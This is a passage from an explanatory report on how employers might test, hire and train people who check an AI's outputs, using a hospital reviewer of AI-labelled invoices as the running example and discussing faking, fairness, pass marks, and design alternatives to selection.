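| Epistemic oversight | Checking what an AI claims | Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, with a short checking task |
| Reliance behaviour | How people used AI in a task they have just finished | Questionnaire by Hou and colleagues |
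| Operational challenge | Decisions that the job requires | A realistic scenario, which still has to be developed for each role |

The last layer comes closest to the airport tests. The third layer seems the weakest for hiring because it uses candidates' own descriptions of their reliance instead of a score. The two-step design could replace the questionnaire and show directly which advice candidates accepted and rejected.

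Nobody has tested this battery as a whole, and Verí presents it as a design for researchers to validate. How to combine the results is still an open question. Adding up the scores would let a candidate make up for a dangerous decision by knowing a lot about AI. Verí therefore suggests that candidates might have to pass each part separately, with automatic failure for serious safety mistakes. But this would also exclude some good candidates. A competent candidate with a 90 percent chance of passing each of four unrelated parts would have only a 66 percent chance of passing all four.

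### Problems that arise once jobs depend on the score

Unlike the volunteers in most of these studies, job applicants have a reason to give flattering answers to a questionnaire. Suppose that one candidate in five exaggerates enough to raise their score by one standard deviation. If exaggerators are no better or worse than the others and the hospital hires the top half, they will make up about 32 percent of the people it hires. If it hires only the top tenth, they will make up about 55 percent. Stricter selection would make a test that everyone answered honestly more useful, but it also rewards exaggeration more.

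Performance tests are harder to fake, because a candidate has to find the errors. But someone who knows that the hospital has planted mistakes may check every label during an hour-long test and then stop checking after a month in the job. Candidates can also tell later candidates which errors to expect, and Verí warns that questions about vocabulary are easy to coach. The hospital would need a large pool of cases and would have to replace them regularly.

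A test can also be unfair to a group of candidates who would do the job equally well. For example, a timed test with long texts could penalise people who read the language slowly but would have enough time at work. Suppose two groups of equal size are equally good at the job, but one scores half a standard deviation lower for this reason. If the hospital hires the top half of all candidates, it will accept 60 percent of the higher-scoring group and 40 percent of the other. US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination, and here the lower rate is two thirds of the higher one.

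Employers should monitor whether a selection test changes the balance of men and women they hire. In the airport study, 70 percent of the screeners hired with the X-Ray Object Recognition Test were men, compared with 31 percent of those hired without it. The difference may only reflect who applied. To find out, an employer would have to compare the share of men among applicants with the share among the people it hired. It should also check whether men and women with the same score later perform equally well.

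Setting a pass mark would also be difficult, because Verí found none that had been validated for the workplace. In the published norms for the short form of AICOS, a typical German-speaking adult answers 8 of the 12 questions correctly, and scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15 percent. These norms show how a person compares with others, but not how much an overseer needs to know. With an alpha of 0.71, the typical error in a score is about half a standard deviation, so many people near any pass mark would pass or fail by chance.

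A test result can also become outdated when the AI changes. Suppose Ana earns a certificate in January for finding planted errors on foreign invoices. In March an update stops the AI from making those errors, but it starts misreading handwritten invoices, which her certificate doesn't cover. Verí recommends that tests emphasise lasting principles and that developers regularly review questions tied to particular products. For a work sample, the hospital could record which version of the AI the test used and retest people after major updates. Airport tests are easier to keep current because guns and knives change slowly.

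### What selection cannot fix

Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that effective overseers need enough power to influence the system and its effects, suitable access to information about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Selection could help with self-control and intentions, but power and information depend largely on the employer and the design of the system, so even an excellent reviewer may lack them.

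Langer and colleagues reach a similar view through signal detection theory. They consider detecting errors essential to oversight. Discrimination and acceptance bias both depend on the task and the system as well as the person. Without replacing Ana, the hospital might improve her discrimination by showing her the original invoice next to the AI's label, and it could change her acceptance bias by telling her how often the AI is right.

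Overseers also need enough time. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept an AI's output without proper checks when a task demands more attention than they have. If checking an invoice takes two minutes and the hospital allows 20 seconds, hiring people with high test scores will achieve little. Organisations can also encourage over-reliance by treating the AI as an authority. If Ana needs her manager's signature to override a label but not to accept one, she has a reason to accept doubtful labels. A hiring test that lets her override labels without a signature wouldn't show how she behaves under that rule.

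Small changes to the interface can matter too. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people in laboratory searches responded faster when targets were rare and missed many of them, but missed fewer when they could correct their answers. This suggests giving the hospital's reviewers a few seconds to take back an acceptance.

Better design can improve performance about as much as selection. Hiring the top half of candidates on a test that correlates at 0.37 with performance would raise average performance by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, on-screen planning controls improved people's written proposals by 0.29 standard deviations without excluding anyone. The comparison is rough because writing proposals differs from overseeing an AI, but it suggests that employers should not assume selection is the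 obvious first step.

Another alternative is to add a second reviewer. For certain systems that identify people remotely, Article 14 already requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because errors that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others, as in Berger and colleagues' data. Employers would also have to pay a second salary.

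### Rejecting people or training them

The hospital could also use test scores to decide what to teach the reviewers it already employs. Mistakes do less harm here than in hiring, where a competent candidate who fails by chance loses a job. A competent reviewer with an unlucky score only spends an afternoon on a course she didn't need. Reviewers also have less reason to exaggerate, provided that the hospital doesn't use the results to decide pay or dismissal. The airport rule combines both uses, since screeners with low scores receive training but can't return to screening until they pass a test.

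For training, a breakdown of the errors is more useful than a total score. A reviewer who accepts almost everything may only need to learn how often the AI is wrong. One who overrides many labels but picks the wrong ones needs examples of where the AI fails. Verí similarly suggests that someone who knows little about AI and someone who knows a lot but doesn't check its output may need different courses. The breakdown would have to come from months of planted errors, because a single test is too noisy to identify a person's problem reliably.

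The two uses also need different evidence. To justify hiring by test score, the hospital must show that people with higher scores later do better work. Assigning courses by test score requires evidence that people learn more from the course matched to their scores than from another one. The hospital could test this by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to their matched course and the other half to a standard one. There is some reason to expect a difference, because the tutorial in the study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju helped people who had overestimated themselves but perhaps not those who had underestimated themselves.
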